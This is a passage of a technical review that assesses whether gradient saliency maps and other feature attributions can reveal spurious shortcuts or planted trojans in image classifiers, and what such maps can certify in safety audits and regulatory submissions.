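Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions, and some participants did recommend the flawed model. But with the plain gradient, the mean rating was about 1.5 points lower for the flawed model than for the sound one, and the median fell from 4 to 2, which suggests that the gradient maps helped. With Integrated Gradients the ratings rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the artificial backgrounds alone had made people suspicious. The study had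 no group that saw predictions without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed.

### Maps that look alike

Adebayo and colleagues also scored maps automatically, using a network trained to tell birds from dogs. They put all the birds on a sky background and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network classified 97% of them correctly. They compared each map with a mask that gives all the importance to the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

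The plain gradient scored 0.62 against this mask and 0.83 against a second mask, which weights the first by an attribution map of the background alone. The paper takes these scores as evidence that the maps identify the flaw. The second score is hard to interpret because the second mask is itself built from an attribution map. VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.98 against the second mask but only 0.075 against the first.

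Another test compared gradient maps of Fashion MNIST images from two networks, one trained on those images of clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The two sets of maps looked fairly similar (SSIM 0.70), but their pixel rankings were unrelated (rank correlation 0.001). An auditor who relied on the look of a map might not notice that someone had loaded the wrong network.

The maps also looked similar when Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the birds and dogs the wrong label and compared maps of the same training images with and without the error. The SSIM was at least 0.73 for every method. They infer that the maps may be no use for finding mislabelled images. But the network got only about 93% of its training images right, so it may never have learned many of the wrong labels, and the maps for those images ought to look the same.

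### A shortcut that the auditor does not know about

In the dog study, every image of the background model showed the flaw. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of some images, and the engineer has no reason to suspect this.

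They planted three kinds of shortcut: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each shortcut always indicated one particular class. The tasks were to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. To check whether a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model flawed if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class, and sound if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every shortcut and class.

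They then used SSIM to compare maps in several ways. The table gives the plain gradient's scores.

| Comparison | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on images with the shortcut, against a mask of the shortcut | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Flawed model against sound model, on images without the shortcut | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
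| Flawed model against sound model, on images with the shortcut | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Sound model on images with the shortcut, against a mask of the shortcut | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 | – | – | – |

The first row is for an auditor who knows what to look for. The gradient maps match the tag moderately well and the blur poorly. Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors who want to confirm a suspected shortcut to use images that contain it and compute the map for the class it indicates. An auditor could also measure reliance directly, without a map, by pasting the tag onto other images and checking whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to verify their models.

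The second row is for an auditor who has only images without the shortcut. A high score would mean that the flawed model's maps look like a sound model's, so the auditor would have no reason to suspect a flaw. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The trial lacks a comparison between two sound models. If their maps differ just as much, the difference is not evidence of a flaw.

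### False alarms on sound models

The last row of the table covers models that the researchers had checked and found not to rely on the tag. These models' gradient maps still resembled a mask of the tag. On the dog images, the sound model's maps matched the mask better than the flawed model's did (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor who saw a bright tag in such a map could reject a sound model.

Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Guided Backprop had the best score for known tags in all three tasks, but its maps for the flawed and sound models were also the most similar. This may be partly because tags have sharp edges, which gradient maps can trace even in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues also suggest that the findings of Shah and colleagues might explain some of their results, since none of their models had adversarial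 training. Repeating the trial with robust models would test this.

But SSIM may exaggerate the false alarms. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried the same measures on artificial heat maps for simple shapes with a planted stripe. The score for a known flaw was 1.000 when the maps marked exactly the right places and 0.965 when they were pure noise. For an unknown flaw, the scores were 0.991 and 0.996. Scores like these can't separate a perfect method from a useless one. The real maps in the 2022 study had more varied scores, so the measure is not always this insensitive, but inferring from an SSIM of 0.76 that a sound model's map would fool a person is risky.

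### Two hundred people, some of them warned

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also ran a trial with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. As in the earlier study, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. The researchers told a randomly chosen group, but not the others, that the model might rely on spurious signals.

The trial tested SmoothGrad, TCAV and influence functions, but not the plain gradient. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as "striped", that the user has defined with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

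| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so people were less confident in the model but did not reject it. Surprisingly, the warning did not help the SmoothGrad group. TCAV can expose a flaw only if someone first thinks of the right concept to test.

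The SmoothGrad group gave the sound model a median rating of 4 with or without the warning, so the false alarms suggested by the SSIM scores did not appear there.

### Information in the maps that people miss

People may fail to find a flaw because the maps contain no trace of it, or because they can't recognise the trace. Cardozo and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by replacing the person with a trained classifier. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to use heat maps to distinguish flawed models from sound ones, using 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. Training many models also provides the comparison missing from the 2022 study, since the classifier has to ignore differences that arise between any two sound models.

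| Images | Square | Stripe | Noise over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Class with the shortcut, artefact absent | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| Other classes, artefact absent | 59% | 69% | 61% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The second row shows that a heat map can contain evidence of a shortcut that is not in the image. Cardozo and colleagues report that people often can't see this evidence.

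This doesn't give an auditor a way to find unknown flaws. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into flawed and sound, all with the same artefact. To train such a set, an auditor would already have to know what flaw to look for. The images are also much simpler than photographs or X-rays.

### Triggers planted in ImageNet classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve backdoors, also called trojans, in ImageNet classifiers by altering the training data. The trigger for each backdoor was a small patch pasted onto the image, a change in the style of the whole image, or a natural object.

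They tested sixteen attribution methods, but only on the patch triggers, where the correct pixels are known. For 100 images with the triggers, they computed the correlation between each attribution map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They did this for a ResNet50 and a VGG19. The baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the network.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient and four methods that work by changing the input beat it on average, but only modestly. The remaining methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did not beat it even on average. The paper plots the correlations without giving averages. Occlusion covers one square at a time, so a square patch is a nearly ideal target for it. Casper and colleagues add that it may not do as well with other flaws, since it has trouble with very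 small features, very large ones and combinations.

An earlier version of the analysis measured the average distance between each map and the mask, and included a blank map as a baseline. Only occlusion consistently beat the blank map, which is hard to beat because it is correct at every pixel outside the trigger. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a map gets closer to the mask than a blank one only if its values are on average more than 19 times as large inside the trigger as outside. A map in which the trigger was ten times as bright as everything else would score worse than the blank map, even though a person would easily see the trigger.

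One bright spot in an odd place may be enough to make an auditor look more closely, even if the map doesn't cover the trigger. A map that marked only a single pixel of the trigger would beat the blank map. Correlation is a fairer score, because a map with a uniformly bright trigger and a uniformly dim background gets a perfect 1 whatever the contrast. But it still measures how closely a map matches the trigger's outline, and no participants in this trial looked at the attribution maps.

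### The image has to show the fault

Casper and colleagues' more basic objection is that an attribution method explains the output for a given input, so it can only be used to study features the auditor already has examples of. Their test gave the methods images containing the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trojan would not have. Someone with a hundred misclassified images showing the same odd patch could probably spot the patch without a map. In a large user study that Adebayo and colleagues cite, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found attribution maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

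*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example with a red patch planted in the training data. A network misclassifies a photograph of a sheep as a cow. The photograph doesn't contain the patch, so a Grad-CAM map of the photograph can't show that the network relies on the patch. The paper instead finds the training image that most influenced the prediction and maps which of that image's pixels were responsible, and this map marks the patch.

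The objection is weaker for the plain gradient than for Grad-CAM. Feature leakage makes gradient maps a poor guide to the current image, but it could help an auditor who has only clean images, because a bright area in an empty corner might be where a trigger would go. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier detected shortcuts from images without the artefact, which suggests that such traces exist. However, a trojan that worked like the function f2, whose gradient is zero at the empty positions, would leave no trace in the map.

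Casper and colleagues recommend methods that need no example of the fault, such as feature synthesis, which uses only the network to search for an image or patch that strongly activates a chosen output. They tested nine such methods by asking 1,000 people to pick each trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing the results of all nine together worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

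They conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than attribution with less information. The synthesis methods had the harder task, but the comparison is uneven because they were scored on people's answers, while the attribution methods were scored on pixel correlations. People shown a gradient map next to an image containing the trigger might well have picked the right option most of the time, if only because they could see the trigger.

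### Searching with language models and queries

Newer trials often replace the human auditor with a language model. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to make decisions using a hidden rule about the fields of a structured input. A separate language model, GPT-5.1, is given some of the decisions and tries to state the rule, and another applies the stated rule to new inputs. GPT-5.1 gets either the decisions alone or the decisions plus the output of a tool, such as the gradient of the trained model's decision with respect to each field. Because every method gets the same decisions, the trial can measure how much a gradient helps beyond the decisions alone, which the 2020 study of dog classifiers could not do. *Pando* also scores how well the stated rule matches the fields that the hidden rule uses.

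*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tests an auditor that uses no gradients. The auditor is a language model that can submit inputs to a prediction model and see only the predictions. The researchers trained 32 models on real data from a clinical trial database, planted three kinds of flaw in their outputs, and set the rules for judging the results before any run. The auditor found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. Clinical models usually have far fewer inputs than an image has pixels, so this result may not carry over to X-rays. For images, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one image patch at a time to look for suspicious cues, and includes a case study on breast masses. That case study looks at flaws that may occur naturally, so its findings can't be checked against a planted flaw.

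The clinical audit also produced false alarms. Many of the other problems the auditor reported were not confirmed by a check on the model itself. The unexpected relationships it found held in later patients no more often than those found by a simple regression scan.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output, and Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed only if the shortcut changed more than 85% of the predictions tested. A real model might rely on a scanner's markings only when the medical evidence is unclear, and its maps would then show even less sign of the flaw on most images.

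## What a gradient map can certify in a safety audit

An auditor may receive only the developer's own maps, without the chance to search the model for flaws. Suppose a company wants approval for a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. It submits saliency maps in which the lungs are bright and the hospital's tag in the corner is dark, and argues that the model relies on the lungs and ignores the tag. Whether this follows depends on how much a derivative at one input reveals about the model's behaviour at other inputs.

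### How far a derivative reaches

Let f be a score, g its gradient at the input x, and d a change to the input. Then

f(x + d) = f(x) + g·d + R

where g·d is the first-order effect of the change and R is everything the linear approximation misses. A saliency map shows the sizes of the entries of g and contains no information about R.

Bounding R requires a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz, which means that the gradients at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Then

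|R| ≤ (L/2)·‖d‖²

where ‖d‖ is the Euclidean length of d. To see why, follow the straight line from x to x + d. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most L·t·‖d‖, and integrating this error over the line gives the factor of one half. Some functions reach the bound exactly. For f(t) = t² at t = 0, the gradient is zero, L is 2, and R equals d².

In the X-ray example, let f be the pneumonia logit minus the "normal" logit, and suppose f is 4 on one image. The tag covers 200 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The gradient over those pixels has length 0.02, and L is 0.1. Swapping in another hospital's tag turns 100 pixels from black to white or the reverse, so ‖d‖ = 10. The first-order effect is at most 0.2, but R can be as large as 5, which is enough to reverse the diagnosis.

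The bound guarantees the same diagnosis only when the change to the tag has a length of at most about 8.7. If the tag were black in the map, meaning its gradient was zero, this limit would rise only to 8.9. Nearly all of the guarantee therefore comes from L, which the map does not show.

For a ReLU network, no finite L exists, because the gradient jumps wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. Within a region where no unit switches, the network is exactly linear and R is zero. The distance from x to the edge of this region is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all hidden units, where z is a unit's input before the ReLU. For f2 at e_3, this distance is 1/3, so a full-sized signal, which has length 1, lies outside the region.

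A network for photographs applies millions of ReLUs to each image, so the nearest edge of the linear region around an image x is probably much closer to x than any visibly edited copy. Past that edge, the gradient at x doesn't limit how steep the function can become. A developer could instead prove an upper bound on the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of x, as Ghitu and colleagues do for small networks, and that proof would be evidence an auditor could use without the map.

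### Four claims an audit might rest on a map

A gradient map directly supports the claim that the model is sensitive to a given part of the image, but only for small changes to that image. The auditor should ask for the gradient of the difference between two logits, because a single logit can change without affecting the decision. Brightness is also a poor guide to the sensitivity of a whole region. If all 200 tag pixels have a derivative of about 0.0014, a single lung pixel with a derivative of 0.1 looks 70 times as bright. But changing every tag pixel by the same small amount, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it nearly three times as much as changing the lung pixel by that amount.

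A non-zero derivative proves that a model uses a region only in the sense that some small change there would alter the output. When auditors say a model uses a region, they usually mean that the region contributed substantially to the decision, which the derivative doesn't prove. On BlockMNIST, gradient maps highlighted a pattern that the predictions hardly ever needed, and in the X-ray trials, they highlighted tags that sound models did not rely on. A highlighted tag is a good reason to test whether the model relies on it, but not a reason to reject the model.

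The company in the example wants to infer that the model does not use that region, which is the weakest of the four inferences. One change that alters the output is enough to show that a model uses a region, but showing that it doesn't requires every change in the stated set to leave the output the same on every image the claim covers. A gradient near zero rules out only a first-order effect of very small changes on one image.

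A region that the model uses can be dark for several reasons. The score may have levelled off, as in min(1, x1 + x2), or a detector may respond only to a full-sized signal. The model may use the tag only when the lungs look ambiguous, and the submitted images may all be clear cases. The display can also hide a dependence. Software usually scales a map to its brightest pixel, so one very bright pixel in the lungs makes the tag look darker.

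A map that fails to highlight the tag when the model uses it is also worse than one that highlights the tag when the model doesn't. An auditor can test a highlighted tag and clear the model, but nobody has a reason to test a tag that wasn't highlighted.

*The model would make the same decision if that region changed.* This claim is weaker than the previous one, since a model can respond to the tag and still have enough evidence from the lungs to reach the same diagnosis. It is often the claim that matters for safety. A map does not establish it, because the answer depends on R and on the margin between the classes. But an auditor can easily test any particular change by making it and running the model again.

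### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that a developer who submits Integrated Gradients or SHAP instead of the plain gradient can make these problems worse.

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves its main theorem for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output on a given input minus its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

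The question is how the output changes as one feature varies within a distance δ of its current value, with the other features fixed. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", or "flat" and "not flat". Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. The theorem states that

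specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, no rule based on the attribution does better than flipping a coin and ignoring the model, which gives specificity and sensitivity that add up to exactly 1.

The proof is by construction. For any behaviour near x and any attribution value, a piecewise linear function can have that behaviour in an interval around x and be shaped outside the interval to give that attribution. This requires the baseline to include values outside the interval. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions, so two models can behave in opposite ways near x and receive the same attribution.

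A single input t is enough to show this. With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(t) minus f(baseline), however f behaves between the two points. The table uses t = 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Function | Integrated Gradients or SHAP | Input gradient | Effect of a small increase in t |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| min(2t, 3 − 2t) | 1 | −2 | Falls |
| min(2t, 1) | 1 | 0 | None |
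| min(2t, 2 − 2t) | 0 | −2 | Falls |

The first three functions have the same attribution but respond differently to a small increase. The last has an attribution of zero although its output is falling steeply, so the usual reading would lead an auditor to conclude that the model ignores a feature it is using. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a case of this reading in practice, in which researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

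The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a class, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for one very simple class, the models a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope with probability between 1/4 and 1/2.

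The theorem is about what users cannot learn from Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which satisfy both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

### Where the plain gradient stands

Bilodeau and colleagues also state a positive result for the gradient. For any threshold ε, there is a distance δ at which the gradient perfectly distinguishes models whose output changes by at most δε/2 within that distance from models whose output changes by more than δε.

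As worded, this result cannot hold for a rich class of models, because it fixes δ before the model is chosen. For example, one function could be zero everywhere, and another could be zero up to a distance of δ/2 from x and then rise with slope 4ε. At a distance of δ, the second has risen by 2δε, so the functions belong to different groups. Both have zero gradient at x, so no test based on that gradient can separate them. The result holds if δ may depend on the model, or if all the models have L-Lipschitz gradients and δ is at most ε/(2L). As before, an auditor can use the gradient to answer questions about small changes only when something else guarantees that the changes are small enough.

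Their experiments used five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

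SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all the methods performed close to chance.

The image result is surprising for the plain gradient, because changing one pixel by a tenth of its range is close to the kind of change a derivative describes. Rounding error may explain part of it, since Bilodeau and colleagues found that changes of less than about 1% often left the output exactly the same. They also tested only ten pixels per image, one at a time, while an auditor would want to know about whole regions. The result is a reason not to assume that gradients are reliable even for modest changes, but it doesn't measure how well they would work on a hospital tag.

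### What repeated queries achieve

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. Their example is a test for whether the output depends on one feature within a distance δ. It evaluates the model at n random values in that range and reports a dependence if the output moves. It never flags a feature that the model ignores. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of input, and somewhere in the range it changes by at least ε, they give the probability of detection as

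1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the dependence more than 90% of the time. For ten features varied together, the estimated number of queries is roughly 20,000.

Each extra feature multiplies this number by about 2.5, so a 200-pixel tag would need around 10⁸⁰ queries. Random sampling therefore can't prove that a model ignores a tag under all possible changes either. But unlike a gradient map, a query shows exactly how the model responds to the change being tested, and an auditor rarely cares about every way to fill 200 pixels. If the X-rays will carry tags from 40 hospitals, 40 queries per X-ray show how the model responds to each tag on that image.

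### Attributions in current guidance

The clearest recent examples of official guidance that names attribution methods come from finance. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reviews how supervisors handle AI models that are hard to explain. It describes 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which insurers might deploy a complex system only with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model instead.

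The impossibility theorem covers Shapley values. In one sample customer explanation from the insurance guidance, driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Such percentages don't show whether a better driving record would lower the premium.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also discuss counterfactual explanations, such as telling a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. An auditor can check that claim with one query. They report that US banking guidance from 2011 suggests relying more on sensitivity analysis when a bank cannot see inside a vendor's model. That advice fits the theorems better than a requirement to submit attributions.

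They list five limitations of explanation techniques, including that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. Planting flaws in models that resemble the one under review partly solves this problem, because auditors then know what a correct explanation of those models should identify.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) accepts that explanation methods help researchers and developers, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures questionable. It takes this position in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a white paper written partly for experts working to implement the EU's AI Act. Bordt, Finck and colleagues had argued for a similar conclusion on legal, philosophical and technical grounds in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022).

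"Adversarial" here means that the person who supplies the explanation and the person who receives it have conflicting interests, as they do in many audits. A developer can choose the method, baseline, colour scale and images. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so a developer who tries all six can choose among quite different pictures. Developers can also alter a network's gradients without changing its predictions.

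Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have stated their expectations more broadly. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a non-binding draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the draft says labels should describe the model, its performance and how the device uses it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and writes in a 2026 paper that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. A developer could offer a saliency map to help meet either expectation, but a description of the system's limits, backed by tests, would meet them more directly.

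A 2025 international technical specification also treats evaluating explanations as a separate task. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), lists methods for doing so among the contents and auditors among the intended users.

### A gradient score offered as evidence about a robot

Researchers still present input gradients as evidence of what a model depends on, including for systems much larger than the classifiers in most of these experiments. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They found that the influence of the target object on the model's internal state fades in the last layers. Their method, STAR, carries information from earlier layers forward without retraining the model. They use gradients to argue that STAR makes the robot's actions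 depend more on the object. Their claim is about a mechanism, but a safety case for a robot could easily include the same argument.

To get a single score from a sequence of actions, they average the actions into a vector u and compute

s = u·n

where n is u divided by its own length and stays constant during differentiation. They take the gradient of s with respect to the image and calculate what share of its total size falls on the target object. On all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this share was higher with STAR than without it. They call the result consistent with stronger dependence on the object's pixels.

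Because n is fixed, the gradient of s equals the gradient of the length of u, so it measures how pixels affect the size of the averaged action but not its direction. If changing a pixel would turn the arm towards a different object at the same speed, that pixel's gradient would be zero. Direction may matter more than size for a robot that must pick up the right object.

The share can also rise while dependence on the object falls. If the gradient's size totals 2 on the object and 8 elsewhere, the share is 20%. If these fall to 1 and 3, the share rises to 25%, although the action is half as sensitive to the object. The share also did not track success closely. With the same robot model, STAR raised the success rate from 6.8% to 18.8% on the part with altered tasks, but the rate fell by 0.2 to 2 percentage points on three of the five parts. These drops are small enough to be chance, but they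 show that a higher gradient share does not reliably improve performance.

In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the object's pixels with the image's average colour and measured how much the model's internal state changed in a late layer. As controls, they replaced the same number of scattered pixels or a background rectangle of similar area. STAR raised the relative change caused by hiding the object from 0.056 to 0.087. Hiding the object had about twice as much effect as the stronger control with STAR, and 1.8 times as much without STAR.

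This is better evidence than the gradient share because the edit is explicit and has controls. However, it still covers only the internal state. Recording the robot's actions after each edit would show whether the change affects what the robot does. Moving the object or swapping it with another would be more informative than hiding it, since the robot should then reach for the new position.

### What a sounder submission would contain

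A better submission for the X-ray classifier would start with a claim that a test could refute, such as "Replacing the hospital tag with any of the 40 tags in use changes the diagnosis in fewer than 1% of X-rays." This specifies the edit, the output and the threshold, whereas "The model focuses on the lungs" is too vague to test. Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating in advance which results would count for and against a hypothesis. They also want numbers and controls rather than visual inspection of maps, since visual inspection makes it easy to select favourable examples, even unintentionally.

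The developer would then make the replacements and report the results. Useful replacements include tags from other hospitals, a tag that accompanies the opposite diagnosis in the training data, and filled-in background with no tag. Edits of the same size elsewhere in the image would show how much of any effect comes from the editing itself. If two markings carry the same information, the developer also has to replace both together, because the model may use one when the other is missing. The report should give the logits as well as the diagnoses, so that the auditor can see when a replacement almost changed the diagnosis.

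The number of images limits how strong the conclusion can be. If no replacement changes the diagnosis in 300 randomly chosen X-rays, the true rate of changed diagnoses is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the sample resembles the X-rays the model will be used on. With 30 images, the same result would only show that the rate is below about 10%.

A developer who still wants to rely on maps needs to calibrate them on similar models with a known flaw, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. The developer would train several versions of the classifier, plant a dependence on the tag in half of them, and confirm by direct edits which versions have it. Someone who doesn't know which versions those are would then try to identify them from the maps alone. The planted dependences should include both weak and strong ones.

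Suppose the reviewer flags 18 of 20 flawed versions and 6 of 20 sound ones, and that one in ten models submitted for approval has this flaw. A clean result then lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 1.6%, while a flag raises it only to 25%. If the reviewer catches 12 of the 20 flawed versions instead of 18, a clean result lowers the probability only to 6%. These figures are uncertain because 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%. *Pando* provides a template for this kind of calibration in language models.

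Gradients can also help to choose which images to edit. They take little computation even for 100,000 X-rays, and the images with the largest gradients on the tag are a sensible place to start. The developer should test a random sample as well, because a model can depend on the tag in images where its gradient is small.

Finally, the submission should report failures by listing every attribution method and setting the developer tried, the planted flaws the reviewer missed, and the X-rays on which a replacement changed the diagnosis. Sarpong and Commey's proposed ten-item checklist for reporting an attribution's assumptions, such as its baseline, would cover part of this. The changed diagnoses are probably the most useful to the auditor. If 4 of 300 diagnoses change and all 4 come from underexposed X-rays, the auditor knows to request more underexposed X-rays next.
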